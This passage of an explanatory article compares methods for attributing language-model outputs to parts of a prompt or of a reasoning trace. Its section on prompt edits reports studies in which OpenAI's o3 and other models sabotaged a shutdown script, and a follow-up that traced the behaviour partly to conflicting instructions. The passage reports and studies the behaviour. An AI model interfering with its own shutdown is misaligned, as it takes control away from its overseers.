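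If replies to the original prompt have an average similarity of 0.90 to each other and 0.88 to replies to the edited prompt, the word made little difference. If the 0.88 were 0.70 instead, the word probably mattered. A statistical test estimates how likely a difference that large would be by chance.

With three replacements for each of 50 words and 20 replies per version, this would take 3,020 calls. Testing so many words also produces false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, two or three of the 50 words would appear significant by chance even if none had an effect.

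Rauba and colleagues sometimes read too much into their results. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and they concluded that the method "confirms the LLM's stability". But a test with few replies can easily miss a real effect. Their paper gives illustrative examples and checks the method's settings, but it doesn't test whether words known to matter get high scores.

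### Interactions between passages

Some answers depend on a combination of passages. For example, to identify a musician who worked with a particular band and released an album in a certain year, a model may need one sentence about the collaboration and another about the album. Scoring each sentence separately can show that both mattered, but not that the answer depended on having both together.

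*SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* look for such combinations without testing all of them. In one example from *SPEX* (2025), the method picked out, from 128 sentences, the three that human annotators had labelled as relevant. A text of that length has 341,376 possible groups of three sentences.

Butler and Agarwal (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs tens of thousands of calls, though. They observed that when a large group of passages interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. ProxySPEX uses this pattern to narrow the search. It trains decision trees to predict the model's output from which passages are present, then extracts the important combinations from the trees. It needed a tenth as many calls as SPEX and reconstructed the model's outputs about 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that score passages separately. Several thousand calls may be reasonable for investigating a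 serious failure, but they are too many for someone who wants to edit a prompt and see a new map immediately.

### Explaining a closed model with another model

A smaller open model can also stand in for a closed one. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes a fixed reply from the closed model and has the open model calculate how likely that reply would be as parts of the prompt change, which requires far fewer calls to the closed model. Picov and Goru report more informative scores than leave-one-out sampling on questions that require combining facts, and on a small set of questions with hand-labelled words.

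The scores describe what the open model responds to, and the closed model may respond to something else. Rauba and colleagues ranked the words in one medical prompt by their effect on seven models. GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of only 0.14 with GPT-3.5's and between −0.07 and 0.04 with those of the five open models. This is only one prompt, and some of the disagreement may be noise, but it is a good reason to check a substitute's highest-scoring sentences on the closed model.

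*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a substitute trained for this purpose. One small network learns which sentences belong together from a model's past prompts and replies. A second uses this to pick the prompt sentences that explain a chosen sentence in the reply. Together the networks have about 181 million parameters, and after training they need no calls to the original model.

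Five language models, including GPT-4o-mini itself, judged the small network's explanations of GPT-4o-mini's replies. The sentence the network scored highest was among the judges' top choices 64 to 75 per cent of the time. This measures whether language models judge the explanation sensible. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds associations, not causes. A sentence on the same topic as the reply could score highly even if removing it would not change the reply.

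They also compared several methods on biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B, where they could calculate gradients. Grad·Input's top sentence was among the top sentences from leave-one-out 25 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for their own network and 76 per cent for a version of LIME that used probabilities. The low figure for Grad·Input fits its poor results elsewhere, though agreement with leave-one-out doesn't prove that a method is faithful.

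*VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) goes further and never queries the model it is meant to explain. It adds up fixed embeddings of the words in the prompt, removes one word at a time and measures how the total changes. The word's score is

score = change in direction × change in length × contribution across the embedding's dimensions

In the example sentence "The AI system processes natural language effectively", "AI" scores 0.89 × 0.76 × 15.67 ≈ 10.6 and "The" scores 0.0018.

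These scores would be the same for Gemini, GPT-4 or any other model, so they can't show what a particular model relied on. In this basic form, they also ignore word order, because a sum is the same in any order. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the third factor gives the word "not" enough weight even when the other two are low. But the formula multiplies the factors, so two low values would pull the score down. VISTA may help someone find the main topic words in a prompt, but it can't help debug a model's reply.

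### Answering a question with prompt edits

A few well-chosen edits to a prompt may answer a specific question about a model better than a score for every word. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would interfere with being shut down. They gave OpenAI's o3 a series of maths problems on an isolated computer. The model received a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script.

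o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the prompt asked it to allow itself to be shut down. The difference is 72 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 63 to 81, so random variation can't explain the instruction's effect.

The two rates don't show why o3 sometimes disobeyed. It might have been trying to preserve itself, or it might have treated finishing the problems as the more important instruction. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the second explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini stopped resisting. The same wording also stopped the resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

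This is good evidence that conflicting instructions contributed to the behaviour in that test. It doesn't rule out a tendency towards self-preservation, because a model with such a tendency might still follow an instruction that clear. Even no sabotage in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The Palisade team later tested more models and prompts in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) and found sabotage in up to 97 per cent of runs. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions.

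The edit that worked added a sentence that resolved the conflict. A salience map couldn't have pointed directly to this edit, because it scores only the words already in a prompt. Rajamanoharan and Nanda got the idea from reading Gemini's reasoning, then tested it by editing the prompt.

### Resampling a reasoning trace

Researchers can also run this kind of test on a model's written reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues cut off the reasoning just before a chosen sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They compared the final answers with those the model gave when the sentence was kept. If 80 per cent of the continuations reach an answer with the sentence and only 30 per cent reach it without, the sentence has a large effect.

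A model may write nearly the same sentence again, which would make an important step look irrelevant, so Bogdan and colleagues focused on continuations where the new sentence had a different meaning. This measures the effect of taking a different step at that point, including the later effects through everything the model writes afterwards, which gradient scores miss.

The method uses far more computation than testing a prompt. Reasoning with 150 sentences would require 15,000 continuations, many of them long. Researchers could reduce the computation by testing only a few suspicious sentences, or by using fewer continuations to find candidates and more to confirm them.

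Resampling doesn't need gradients or probabilities, but it needs the full reasoning and a way to restart the model partway through that reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues used open models, which allow both. Providers of closed models often hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Outsiders can paste the summary into a new prompt and edit it, but this tests how the model responds to the summary, not how its original reasoning led to the answer.
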